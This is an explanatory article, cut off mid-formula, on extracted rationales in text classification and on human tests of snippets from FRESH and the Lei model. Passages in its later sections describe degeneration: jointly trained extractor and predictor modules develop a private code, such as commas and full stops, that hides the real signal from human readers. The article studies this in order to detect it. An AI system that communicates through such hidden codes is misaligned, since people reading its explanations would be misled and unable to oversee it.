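# Testing extracted rationales on people: readability ratings and classification from the snippet alone

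## What is an extracted rationale, and why show one to people?

Text classification assigns a document to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural networks do this well, but a label alone doesn't show which words produced it. One remedy is to build the classifier in two stages. The first selects a small part of the document, called an extracted rationale or snippet, and the second chooses the label from that part alone. Because a snippet is ordinary text, people can also try to classify the document from it. In studies that test this, participants see only the snippet, choose a label, state their confidence and rate how easy the snippet was to read.

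Anyone can try the task on these two eight-word snippets from the same invented film review. Is the review positive or negative?

> Her scenes are funny, tense and beautifully shot

> drags … script … care … wakes … scenes … tense … beautifully … forgiven

Most people would probably call the first one positive at once. The second takes more work, since "drags" points one way and "beautifully" the other, and it is anyone's guess who forgave what. Here is the whole review, which is positive:

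> The first hour drags. Two brothers inherit a lighthouse and argue about whether to sell it, and the script gives neither of them a reason to care. Then their sister arrives, and the film picks up. Her scenes are funny, tense and beautifully shot, and by the end I had forgiven the first hour.

The first snippet is a contiguous rationale, meaning one unbroken span of text. The second is non-contiguous, made up of separate words from anywhere in the document. An unbroken span isn't always useful. "The script gives neither of them a reason" is also eight words long and fluent, but it would lead most readers to the wrong label.

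### The extractor and the predictor

The two-stage design comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They called the two modules "generator" and "encoder"; "extractor" and "predictor" describe the jobs better. The extractor reads the full document and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask z, with a 1 for every word that stays and a 0 for every word that goes. The predictor receives only the words that stay. Training adjusts both modules together to make the following cost as small as possible on average:

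cost = ‖predictor(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the document and y is the correct output, which in the main experiment was a beer drinker's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where the selection switches on or off, so more gaps mean a larger penalty. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much length and gaps matter. Both film snippets above have the same length penalty, 8λ₁. The selection switches on and off once for the unbroken span, giving a gap penalty of 2λ₂, and eight times for the scattered words, giving 16λ₂.

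The extractor learns without labels showing which words to select. It tries out masks, and training makes the masks that led to a low loss more probable. Lei and colleagues checked the results on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences on appearance, smell and so on. When the system selected words to explain the appearance rating, 96% of them fell inside sentences about appearance, against 81% for a baseline that used attention weights (a network's internal scores for how heavily it draws on each word). So the extractor finds the right topic, but this check doesn't measure whether a reader could tell from those words that the beer looked good or bad. Lei and colleagues "assume that a short selection is interpretable" rather than testing it, and focus on making the selection sufficient for the predictor. Showing snippets to people is a way to test that assumption.

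### Where the word comes from, and what a good rationale should be

People produced the first rationales. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to label film reviews and highlight the words and phrases that gave reasons to see the film or avoid it. They called these highlights "rationales". One of the three authors marked up 1,800 reviews, typically with between eight and nine highlights each. They wanted a classifier to learn more from the same number of documents, and the highlights raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

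Such human highlights record what a person regards as evidence, and people sometimes disagree about it. Zaidan and colleagues found four cases in which one annotator had highlighted a passage as support for a positive label and another had highlighted part of the same passage as support for a negative one. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Lei and colleagues also use the word "rationale", but their rationales are selected by an extractor that learns from document labels alone, so they need not resemble anything a person would mark.

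That raises the question of what makes a selection good. Lei and colleagues asked for rationales that are short, coherent (phrases, not isolated words) and sufficient, meaning that the snippet alone leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added that a rationale should be comprehensive: the words left behind should not be enough to work out the label. If X is the document, R the rationale, Rᶜ the remainder and Y the label, their two main conditions are

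- sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)
- comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the label, and h is a margin that the researcher sets. They folded shortness and coherence into a third condition, compactness, which caps the number of selected words and the number of switches. "Her scenes are funny, tense and beautifully shot" does well on sufficiency and compactness. It fails comprehensiveness, because the remainder still contains "I had forgiven everything that came before". The list has lasted, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) gives the same three conditions.

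Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both describe how much information some text carries about a label. In practice, a neural network measures this, and it can use regularities that no reader would notice. Coherence is the criterion most closely related to readers, but the training objective represents it only by a count of gaps.

### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Researchers had often conflated the two. The distinction is now standard, and a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), draws it in much the same terms.

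An explanation can have either quality without the other. Yu and colleagues give a beer review that complains of sediment and a washed-out colour and compares the drink to swamp water. One of the extractors they tested passed over all this and selected a full stop, the word "looks", and the word "no" twice. The predictor had nothing else to go on, so the snippet is faithful in the sense that it contains everything the predictor used. As an explanation it is hopeless. A person might guess "negative" from the two noes, but would have no idea what was wrong with the beer. (Yu and colleagues call this failure degeneration: the two modules settle on a private code for the label.)

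Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a classifier with a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator's output will sound like a person's reasons, but it need not reflect what the classifier did. They think this may be the worst combination when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

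The two-module design deals with part of this problem. In most modern language models, the internal representation of each word already mixes in information from the words around it, so a heat map that colours "beautifully" bright red does not establish that the model relied on that word. With an extractor, the predictor receives only the selected words, so even a complicated predictor cannot have used the rest of the document. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) argue for the design on this basis. Their version, FRESH, keeps this property while training the two modules separately.

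"Faithful", as Jain and colleagues define it, means only that we know which words the predictor had. We still don't know how the predictor got from those words to a label or why the extractor chose them, and they acknowledge both gaps. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the snippet, because no person takes part in the training and no term in the loss goes up when a snippet is baffling.

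Some researchers think this is right. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer from radiology reports and has learned, from skewed training data, to rely on the name of the hospital. People would want to see symptoms, so a measure that rewards resemblance to human highlights would give the hospital's name a low score, even though it drove the prediction. The paper therefore measures only how well the predictor performs on a limited share of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg, in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model was right.

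These are good reasons not to train a model to please its readers, and not to treat readers' approval as evidence of faithfulness. They are weaker objections to testing what people can do with a snippet when the model's design already determines which words the predictor received. The hospital's name can alert a doctor only if the doctor reads it and understands why it is in the snippet.

### Putting a person in the predictor's place

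The idea of testing an explanation by having someone predict from it is older than FRESH. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In their pilot study, which used pictures rather than text, participants had to assign each new picture to one of six groups of animals, such as kinds of fox. They were right 87.5% of the time when shown a few typical and a few atypical examples of each group, and 56% of the time when shown all the pictures. Only four people took part, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in journal-club slides on the paper, so the figures are suggestive at best. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) turns the 2016 definition into a formal condition that two routes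 must lead to the same answer. In one, the input is put into human terms and a person predicts from it. In the other, the model predicts and its output is put into human terms.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes experiments with real users on real tasks, experiments with people on simplified tasks, and measurements that involve no people. Forward simulation is one of the simplified tasks. A person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

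Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that predicting a model's output from an explanation is trivially easy if the explanation gives the output away, and many do. In their test, people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on different inputs. Some knowledge of the subject doesn't help them much either, because the test items are balanced between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. A rationale, however, is supposed to give the label away, which is what sufficiency means. A snippet test therefore checks only whether the text by itself points a human reader to a label, not whether the reader has learned how the model behaves.

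Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) had already run a similar test in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They showed people only the fragments that an explanation method ranked highest and asked them to guess the document's class. The method gained a point for a confident guess that matched the model's prediction and half a point for a hesitant one, and lost the same amounts for mismatches. But their classifier received the entire document, so people had less text to work from than the model did. When an extractor selects the only words a predictor receives, people can work from the same text as the predictor. Jain and colleagues gave people exactly those words in a small user study that also asked for readability ratings.

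The two studies also counted different answers as correct. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni counted answers that matched the model's prediction, even when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues scored readers against the true label, which measures human accuracy. The two measures can differ only when the model is wrong. In a two-class task, a reader who picks the true label in such a case disagrees with the model.

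Tests of either kind are uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included a human study. Some of the 128 did little more than ask participants a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable.

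The true share is certainly higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. It would have missed the paper by Jain and colleagues, whose abstract mentions "manual evaluations" but none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got a somewhat higher figure by having a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers agreed with their own in 88% of a sample of 25. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

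## How was the 2020 study that combined both tests run, and what did it find?

Jain and colleagues built FRESH as a simpler alternative to the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues. They compared the two by scoring each system's predictor automatically and testing snippets from both on people. Random snippets and human highlights served as reference points.

### How FRESH makes a snippet

Ordinary gradient training can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice of words in small steps, so the Lei model has to learn from random draws, which makes its training unstable. FRESH avoids this problem by splitting the work into stages.

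1. An ordinary classifier, the "support model", learns the task from full documents.
2. An importance measure, such as the gradient of the support model's output with respect to each word, gives every word a score.
3. A fixed rule turns the scores into a snippet of k words. It takes either the k words with the highest scores or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total.
4. A separate predictor learns to choose the label from these snippets alone.

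Here is an invented sentence with invented scores:

| The | plot | drags | but | her | scenes | are | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

With k = 3, the first rule gives "drags … scenes … wonderful", which has a total score of 0.82. The second gives "scenes are wonderful", with a total of 0.55. The span has a much lower total importance, but it is a phrase someone might say. It also leaves out "drags", the only word that suggests a negative review, which helps readers if the review is positive and misleads them if it isn't.

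The rule can serve as the extractor, or another network can be trained to reproduce its selections. Any importance measure can be used, because the predictor receives only the snippet, even if the scores misrepresent the support model. The predictor also has no influence on the selection, so training can't produce a private code between the two modules.

### The two tasks

The study used 100 test items from each of two datasets, Movies and MultiRC. Both come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built from existing collections in which people had marked the evidence for each label.

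The Movies dataset contains the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. The reader has to say whether a review is positive or negative. The test set is evenly split, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The collection leaves out reviews with middling ratings, which makes the task easier, but Zaidan and colleagues note that most of the reviews mix praise, criticism and plain description, and that a mostly critical review can end in a recommendation.

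Their annotators were told not to go out of their way to mark everything, so DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, to mark all the evidence for the label in the test reviews. These highlights cover 31% of a review on average and 91% at most.

To build the reading-comprehension task MultiRC, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Looking Beyond the Surface*, 2018) asked crowd workers to write questions that no single sentence of a short passage could answer. They showed other workers each necessary sentence by itself, and threw out the question if a majority thought any one sentence was enough to answer it. The remaining questions need 2.4 sentences on average, and those sentences are often not next to each other.

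One passage summarises the plot of a thriller. Mary finds an injured man and hits him with a golf club. Five sentences later the news reports that a teacher, Timothy Emser, is missing, and later we learn that Emser survived. The sentence "He stalks Mary many ways" follows. The question is who is stalking Mary, and both "Timothy" and "The man she hit" are correct answers. A reader who sees only that sentence knows that somebody is stalking Mary, but not who.

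DeYoung and colleagues paired every question with each of its candidate answers and labelled each pair true or false. A MultiRC "document" in the study is therefore a passage with a question and one proposed answer. The test set has 4,848 such items but only 83 passages, so 100 items can't all come from different passages.

### What the readers saw and did

Each dataset had seven kinds of snippet: human highlights, plus a contiguous and a non-contiguous version from each of FRESH, the Lei model and random selection.

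Snippets other than the human highlights were fixed at 30% of the document's length for Movies and 20% for MultiRC. The Lei model determines snippet length itself, so Jain and colleagues cut its output to match. A Movies test review averages 795 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so a 30% snippet is about 240 tokens, or about eleven sentences at the usual sentence length in these reviews. A MultiRC snippet is about 58 tokens, or three sentences.

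The non-contiguous versions have the same number of tokens, but with gaps between them. Picking 30% of the tokens in a film review at random produces about 170 fragments, seven in ten of which are a single token. FRESH's highest-scoring words can cluster, so its non-contiguous snippets may be less fragmented.

The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three of them read each snippet. They answered three questions:

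- which label is right (positive or negative for a film review, true or false for a proposed answer)
- how confident they were, on a four-point scale
- how easy the text was to read and understand, from 1 to 5

The MultiRC screen numbered the confidence options from 0 to 3, but the published results use a scale from 1 to 4. Jain and colleagues evidently added one to each answer before averaging, since one published MultiRC average is 3.50, above the screen's maximum of 3.

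An institutional review board approved the study, which was open only to workers in the United States. Each task paid $0.24 and took a median of two minutes, which works out to $7.20 an hour. If every task held one snippet, the study had 4,200 tasks (two datasets, seven kinds of snippet, 100 items, three workers) and cost about $1,000 before fees. Because each document appeared in several versions, a worker might have seen the same film review more than once.

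The Mechanical Turk workers took a median of two minutes. The four people who classified whole reviews for Zaidan and colleagues were faster, averaging between half a minute and one and three-quarter minutes per review. The comparison is rough, since the Mechanical Turk workers had two more questions to answer and their median isn't for film reviews alone, but it provides no evidence that the snippets saved anyone time.

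Jain and colleagues compared the majority label of the three workers with the true label. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single reader. For example, if each worker independently had a 75% chance of being right, the majority would be right 84% of the time. The accuracies below are for majority votes of three workers, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse.

The paper reports 84% and 89% agreement among the workers. Both figures are well above their accuracy with any of the MultiRC spans, so if the figures cover all the kinds of snippet, workers must often have agreed on a wrong answer. That would make sense, because three people who read the same misleading span have the same reason to get the answer wrong.

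### What the readers got right

Six of the fourteen accuracies are enough to show how different the two tasks were:

| Task | What readers saw | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | Human highlights | 99% |
| Movies | FRESH span | 92% |
| Movies | Random span | 84% |
| MultiRC | FRESH span | 69% |
| MultiRC | Random span | 65% |
| MultiRC | Lei span | 57% |

On Movies, people did well with FRESH spans. There was no condition in which they read the full review, but the annotators in the study by Zaidan and colleagues did exactly that, and they matched the true label between 92% and 97% of the time. Readers of FRESH spans reached the bottom of that range with less than a third of the text. (They had the benefit of a majority vote, and the annotators didn't.)

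Readers still got 84% right when the starting point of the span was chosen at random. Each random span was about eleven sentences of a review whose author had a strong opinion. Suppose that a review contains eight highlights, roughly the average in the annotations by Zaidan and colleagues, and that they fall independently and evenly across the text. The chance that a span covering 30% of the review misses all of them is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The true chance is likely to be higher because real highlights probably cluster more than this, for instance in a closing verdict, but most random spans will still contain something that a person would count as evidence. Where readers went wrong, the span may often have held misleading evidence, such as a complaint from a review that was favourable overall.

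FRESH halved the number of errors, from 16 reviews in 100 to 8, which is a real improvement if it holds up with more documents. But readers could reach most of that 92% accuracy just by seeing a large enough piece of a film review.

The 99% accuracy for human highlights is higher than the accuracy of people who read the whole review, probably because the annotators marked evidence *for the label*, so their highlights also revealed something about the answer. In a positive review with many complaints, they would mark the praise and leave out the complaints, giving the reader a one-sided text. This makes 99% a demanding standard for an extractor, which isn't given the true label and would have to work it out before it could select such a snippet.

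On MultiRC, by contrast, readers of spans from the Lei model were 57% accurate. Always choosing the larger class would score about the same, since that class makes up 57% of the full test set, though its share of the 100 sampled items could differ a little. The readers may not have answered this way, but their accuracy shows no sign that the spans helped.

FRESH spans did better, at 69%, but random spans reached 65%. The difference of four items in 100 is too small to rule out chance.

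The way Khashabi and colleagues built the questions probably explains much of this. They filtered out questions that could be answered from one sentence, and the sentences needed to answer the remaining questions are 2.4 sentences apart on average. The span is only about three sentences long, so it will often contain one needed sentence and miss another. People can do the task when they have the whole passage. When they judged each proposed answer separately, they reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed correct answers and false alarms) of 82% on the test set, against 48% for coin tosses. So the spans seem to lack information that readers need, and a better extractor might not have helped much if it still had to choose one short span.

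It is also unclear how much of the 65% or 69% came from the spans. Readers have to see the question and the proposed answer, and some answers are easy to guess. One MultiRC question asks what human children learn by playing games and sports, and "They learn to follow rules and work together" sounds right without any passage. A condition with the question and answer but no snippet would have shown how well people do by guessing. Without it, 57% is the best available baseline, and it may be too low.

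### Readers compared with the trained predictor

Jain and colleagues also measured the trained models' macro F1 on the full test sets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| What the model read | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Best FRESH span | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Snippet from the Lei model | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Macro F1 and accuracy aren't interchangeable. Someone who always chose the larger class on MultiRC would have an accuracy of 57% but a macro F1 of only 0.36, since the score for the other class would be zero. With two classes, however, macro F1 can never be higher than accuracy. To see why, let A be the accuracy and e = 1 − A the error rate, and let a and b be the shares of all items that the model correctly puts in the first and second class, so that a + b = A. Then

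macro F1 = a / (2a + e) + b / (2b + e)

For a given A, this is largest when a = b = A/2, where it equals A. So each figure in the table is a lower limit on the predictor's accuracy.

Readers and the predictor were about equally accurate on FRESH spans. On Movies, the predictor's accuracy was at least 94% and the readers' was 92%. On MultiRC, the predictor's was at least 67% and the readers' was 69%. The predictor had been trained on 1,600 labelled reviews for Movies and about 24,000 labelled items for MultiRC. The readers had no such training, but they already knew English and a good deal about the world. The similar accuracy suggests that the Movies spans convey the review's verdict in a form both can use. It doesn't establish that readers and the predictor were right about the same documents, or for the same reasons.

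On MultiRC, a classifier that read the full text reached only 0.68, so the importance scores came from a support model that was not very good at the task. If it often failed to find the answer in the full passage, its scores were unlikely to lead readers to the right sentences. The scores had a much better basis on Movies, where the full-text model reached 0.95.

With the Lei model on MultiRC, the predictor was right at least 62% of the time and readers 57% of the time. The gap is modest, and the two figures come from different numbers of items, but its direction is what one would expect if the predictor had found cues that people didn't use. MultiRC certainly contains some cues. Khashabi and colleagues report that 35% of correct answers appear word for word in the passage, compared with 26% of incorrect ones, and a model trained on thousands of examples can learn to exploit that difference.

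An experiment by DeYoung and colleagues suggests that the snippet may have had little effect on the predictor's output. They trained their own version of the Lei model on MultiRC, and in one run the extractor's training failed and its selections had no overlap with the human highlights. The predictor still reached a macro F1 of 0.65. It received the question and the proposed answer separately from the selected text, so it could have learned which answers tend to be true without using the passage. If so, a predictor can do nearly as well as the full-text model on this task even when its "rationale" does not explain its predictions.

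### What Jain and colleagues concluded

Their main conclusion is that FRESH predicts better than jointly trained systems in both the automatic and manual evaluations, and is more general and easier to train.

On MultiRC, readers were 69% accurate with FRESH spans and 57% accurate with Lei spans. This twelve-point gap is larger than FRESH's lead over random spans on either task, but random spans also beat Lei spans on MultiRC, by eight points. The gap therefore partly reflects how badly the Lei model did, which makes it weaker evidence that FRESH is good at finding what readers need. FRESH's eight-point lead over random spans on Movies is better evidence of that.

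FRESH has higher automatic scores than the Lei model on both tasks, but the size of its lead depends on how one runs the Lei model. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the Lei model from labels alone, it reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on Movies and 0.65 on MultiRC, compared with 0.83 and 0.62 in the FRESH paper. One possible reason is that DeYoung and colleagues didn't limit how much text the model could select, whereas the FRESH paper cut its output to a fixed length, which may remove words that its predictor relied on. Differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap, since instability was one of the reasons for building FRESH.

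A fixed length is still the right choice for comparing snippets, because otherwise a system could help readers by showing them more text. The comparison is evidence about which system makes better use of a given amount of text. It is weaker evidence that training the modules separately is better in general, because a Lei model trained from the start to select exactly 30% of each review might also have done better with readers.

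The tables give less support to the idea that FRESH makes models understandable to people across different kinds of tasks. On MultiRC, readers did about as well as the predictor, but both did poorly, and readers given random text did only slightly worse.

### The dataset they left out

Jain and colleagues also tested FRESH on Evidence Inference, a biomedical dataset, but left the dataset out of the user study because it requires expert knowledge. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman and Barzilay, 2019) describes the task. A model receives a full article about a randomised trial and must determine what it reports about a particular treatment, comparison and outcome, such as whether aspirin reduces the risk of stroke compared with a placebo. The possible labels are a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. Lehman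 and Barzilay attribute the task's difficulty largely to the long, technical articles, which average about 4,800 tokens.

The decision was reasonable because a Mechanical Turk worker, given two minutes and paid $0.24, would often fail to understand a sentence about a trial's results. A wrong answer could then reflect the worker's lack of training as easily as a bad snippet. Medical doctors did all the annotation for *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), an extension of the dataset. When DeYoung and colleagues wanted exhaustive highlights for some of the articles, they hired four medical professionals, who spent an average of 31 minutes on each document at a cost of about $13.

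But medicine is one of the fields where people most want to know what a prediction is based on, and the evidence there makes up a much smaller part of the text. It made up about 4.5% of the text in a sample of articles that DeYoung and colleagues had exhaustively annotated. A random span would rarely include that evidence, so a good extractor could have beaten random selection by a wide margin. Testing this would have required readers with medical training.

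## What does it show when a reader can classify from the snippet alone?

Jain and colleagues scored readers against the true label, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni scored them against the model's prediction. The two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same snippets.

### Two ways to score an answer

Suppose readers classify N documents from snippets. For document n, let yₙ be the true label, ŷₙ the model's prediction and hₙ the reader's answer. Then

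- human accuracy = (number of documents with hₙ = yₙ) / N
- agreement with the model = (number of documents with hₙ = ŷₙ) / N

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, call agreement the "communication success rate". They treat an explanation as a message about the model's decision. The message succeeds if the reader can tell what the decision was, even if the decision was wrong.

An accurate model leaves limited room between the two scores, since they can differ only on its mistakes. With two classes it is easy to work out how much. Let M be the model's accuracy, A the readers' accuracy, and b the share of documents that both get right. The share that both get wrong is then 1 − M − A + b, and with only two labels, two wrong answers must be the same answer. So

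agreement = b + (1 − M − A + b) = 1 − M − A + 2b

The overlap b can't be larger than the smaller of M and A. It also can't be smaller than M + A − 1, or than zero if that number is negative. Putting in these limits gives

|A + M − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |A − M|

On the FRESH spans from film reviews, the model's accuracy is M = 0.94 and the readers' is A = 0.92, so in 100 reviews the model makes 6 mistakes and the readers make 8. If the readers' mistakes include all 6 of the model's, the two disagree about 2 reviews and agreement is 0.98. If no mistakes coincide, they disagree about 14 and agreement is 0.86. Independent mistakes would give an agreement of about 0.87. Readers with an accuracy of 0.92 could therefore have repeated all of the model's errors or none of them.

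The better score depends on what the snippet is for. Agreement suits a snippet meant to show what the model decided, but it penalizes one that helps a reader notice a mistake. If the model calls a review positive because of "not funny at all", a sensible reader will answer "negative". This lowers the agreement score, even though the snippet was especially useful. Human accuracy has the opposite drawback because it penalizes a snippet that clearly conveys a wrong prediction.

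### Ten words from a film review

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) measured agreement in *Learning to Explain*, but called it "human accuracy". They trained a classifier on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, where it reached 90% accuracy. They then trained a second network, the explainer, to pick the ten words in each review that carried the most information about the classifier's output. The classifier was given the whole review, unlike the predictor in FRESH.

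Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the ten words, with neighbouring words kept together, and judged whether the review was positive or negative. Their averaged answers matched the classifier's prediction for 84.4% of 500 reviews. The classifier repeated its original prediction 90.8% of the time when given the same ten words with everything else blanked out. In a second experiment with a different classifier, people saw one selected sentence from each review, and their answers matched the prediction for 77.4% of reviews.

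Classifying reviews with 84.4% accuracy from ten words is impressive, since the reviews average 231 words. Chen and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 83.3% another study found for people who read the full reviews. However, they left out reviews whose snippets came out as "neutral", either because the words expressed no opinion or because the good and bad words balanced out. This removed many of the snippets that had failed to convey the review's sentiment, so the comparison with full reviews is too favourable to the snippets.

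Two later studies kept the film reviews and the ten words but treated undecided readers differently. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, asked 20 Tencent employees to judge 500 reviews and told them to guess at random if they couldn't tell. Agreement ranged from 46% to 93% across nine methods of choosing the words. The team's own method scored highest, and the method of Chen and colleagues scored 83.5%.

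Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, gave 30 university students the words from 50 reviews and let them answer "can't decide". They used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so human accuracy and agreement are the same number. Like Chen and colleagues, they left undecided answers out of the accuracy, but they did report how many there were. That makes it possible to work out roughly what the scores would be if an undecided answer counted as a failure, as in the last column here:

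| Method of choosing ten words | Correct, among decided answers | Undecided | Correct, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | 90.1% | 8.4% | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues | 83.0% | 12.2% | 73% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | 68% |

LIME is an older method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. It scores slightly higher than the method of Chen and colleagues in the first column and clearly lower in the last. If undecided students had tossed a coin, the two methods would have scored about the same, at 78% and 79%. The rule for scoring undecided answers matters more here than the difference between the methods.

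The method of Chen and colleagues scored 84.4%, 83.5% and 83.0% in the three studies. These scores are close partly by luck, because the studies explained different classifiers and used different rules for undecided readers, so they aren't a straightforward replication. It is safer to conclude that ten well-chosen words are usually enough for a person to tell how a classifier labelled a film review.

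### Why the reader should be a person

A neural network could also classify the snippets, and more cheaply than people. The main reason to use people is the risk of degeneration, in which the extractor and predictor develop a private code.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give the simplest example in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. The extractor selects a single comma from every document of one class and a single full stop from every document of the other. The predictor then labels almost every document correctly, but the snippets are useless to anyone else.

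The code can arise because the extractor receives the full document and can work out the label itself. Most documents contain at least one comma and one full stop, so both signals are nearly always available. At first the predictor doesn't associate commas with either label. But both modules are trained on the same prediction error, and any accidental link between commas and negative reviews reduces that error and so tends to grow.

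The cost function of Lei and colleagues doesn't prevent this. The penalty for selecting a comma in the middle of a review is λ₁ for its length plus 2λ₂ for the two switches. The penalty for the unbroken eight-word span from the lighthouse review is 8λ₁ + 2λ₂. If both lead to the right label, the comma is the better solution under this function, and it also counts as sufficient.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Their explainer receives the classifier's output along with the text, so it could signal the label just by which words it keeps. For example, it might keep the second half of every positive review and the first half of every negative one. To prevent this, they train another network to recover the classifier's output from the words the explainer leaves out, and penalise the explainer when that network succeeds.

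Liang and colleagues then removed this safeguard. A network trained on the selected words still matched the classifier's output 99.3% of the time. But the classifier itself repeated its original answer just 78.3% of the time when given only those words, and 97.6% of the time when given only the unselected words. The trained network had evidently learned to use something in the selection that made little difference to the classifier. With the safeguard in place, both the trained network and the classifier scored above 98% on the selected words. They don't report how people did with the words selected without the safeguard, which would have been a good test of whether human readers notice this kind of hidden signal.

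The case for a human reader can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reader sees no part of the document except the snippet.
2. The reader hasn't been trained together with the extractor and gets no feedback, so has no chance to learn a private code.
3. The reader chooses the right label more often than would be possible without the snippet.
4. Therefore the snippet, read as ordinary language, carries information about the label.

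The second premise depends on how the study is run, because readers who learned the correct answer after every snippet would soon work out what the comma meant. The third premise needs a comparison with readers who have no snippet, which the MultiRC test lacked. The conclusion is also modest. The word "great" in a film review carries information about the review's label, but not about what was great about the film.

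### A code that people could read, and one they couldn't

Treviso and Martins tested the argument almost directly, because they built an explainer whose training encouraged it to develop a code. The explainer picks a few words from a document and passes them to a simple linear classifier, the "layperson", which is trained to recover the prediction of a third model. That model has already processed the whole document, and the experiment doesn't establish that it used the chosen words. Training adjusts the explainer and the layperson together, much as it does with an extractor and a predictor.

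They took three precautions against a trivial code:

- The explainer could not choose any of 127 very common words, such as "the".
- It received the model's prediction only some of the time, and by the end of training only 20% of the time.
- An extra term in the loss rewarded the explainer for internal representations from which a small network could reproduce those of the model.

People then took the layperson's place. They classified 200 film reviews from IMDB and 200 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, the readers saw the whole hypothesis but only the selected words of the premise. Each task had two readers, who didn't know which method had chosen the words and saw the items in random order. The selected words appeared as a shuffled cloud, so a reader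 who saw "not" and "good" couldn't tell whether they belonged together.

The table compares the jointly trained explainer with two simpler methods, which choose the words with the largest gradients or the largest attention weights.

| Task | Method | Average words shown | Agreement, people | Agreement, machine reader | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Gradient | 5 | 73.5% | 84.5% | 73.0% |
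| IMDB | Attention | 5 | 89.25% | 93.0% | 88.25% |
| IMDB | Joint training | 2.7 | 96.75% | 98.5% | 89.25% |
| SNLI | Gradient | 4 | 65.75% | 72.5% | 76.75% |
| SNLI | Attention | 4 | 72.0% | 76.5% | 82.75% |
| SNLI | Joint training | 2.8 | 58.0% | 93.5% | 70.0% |

On IMDB, the jointly trained explainer reduced one positive review to "great excellent" and one negative review to "bland badly something". People agreed with the model 96.75% of the time from snippets averaging fewer than three words, so if the snippets are a code, it relies on the ordinary English meanings of the words.

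But human accuracy was only one point higher than with the attention words, while agreement was 7.5 points higher. Most of the gain must therefore have come from reviews that the model got wrong, and the two-class formula makes it possible to estimate how much. The machine reader's scores imply that the model was right on between 90% and 93% of the 200 reviews, and the human scores lower the upper limit to 92.5%. Rearranging the formula, the share of reviews that the readers and the model both got wrong is

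(agreement + 1 − A − M) / 2

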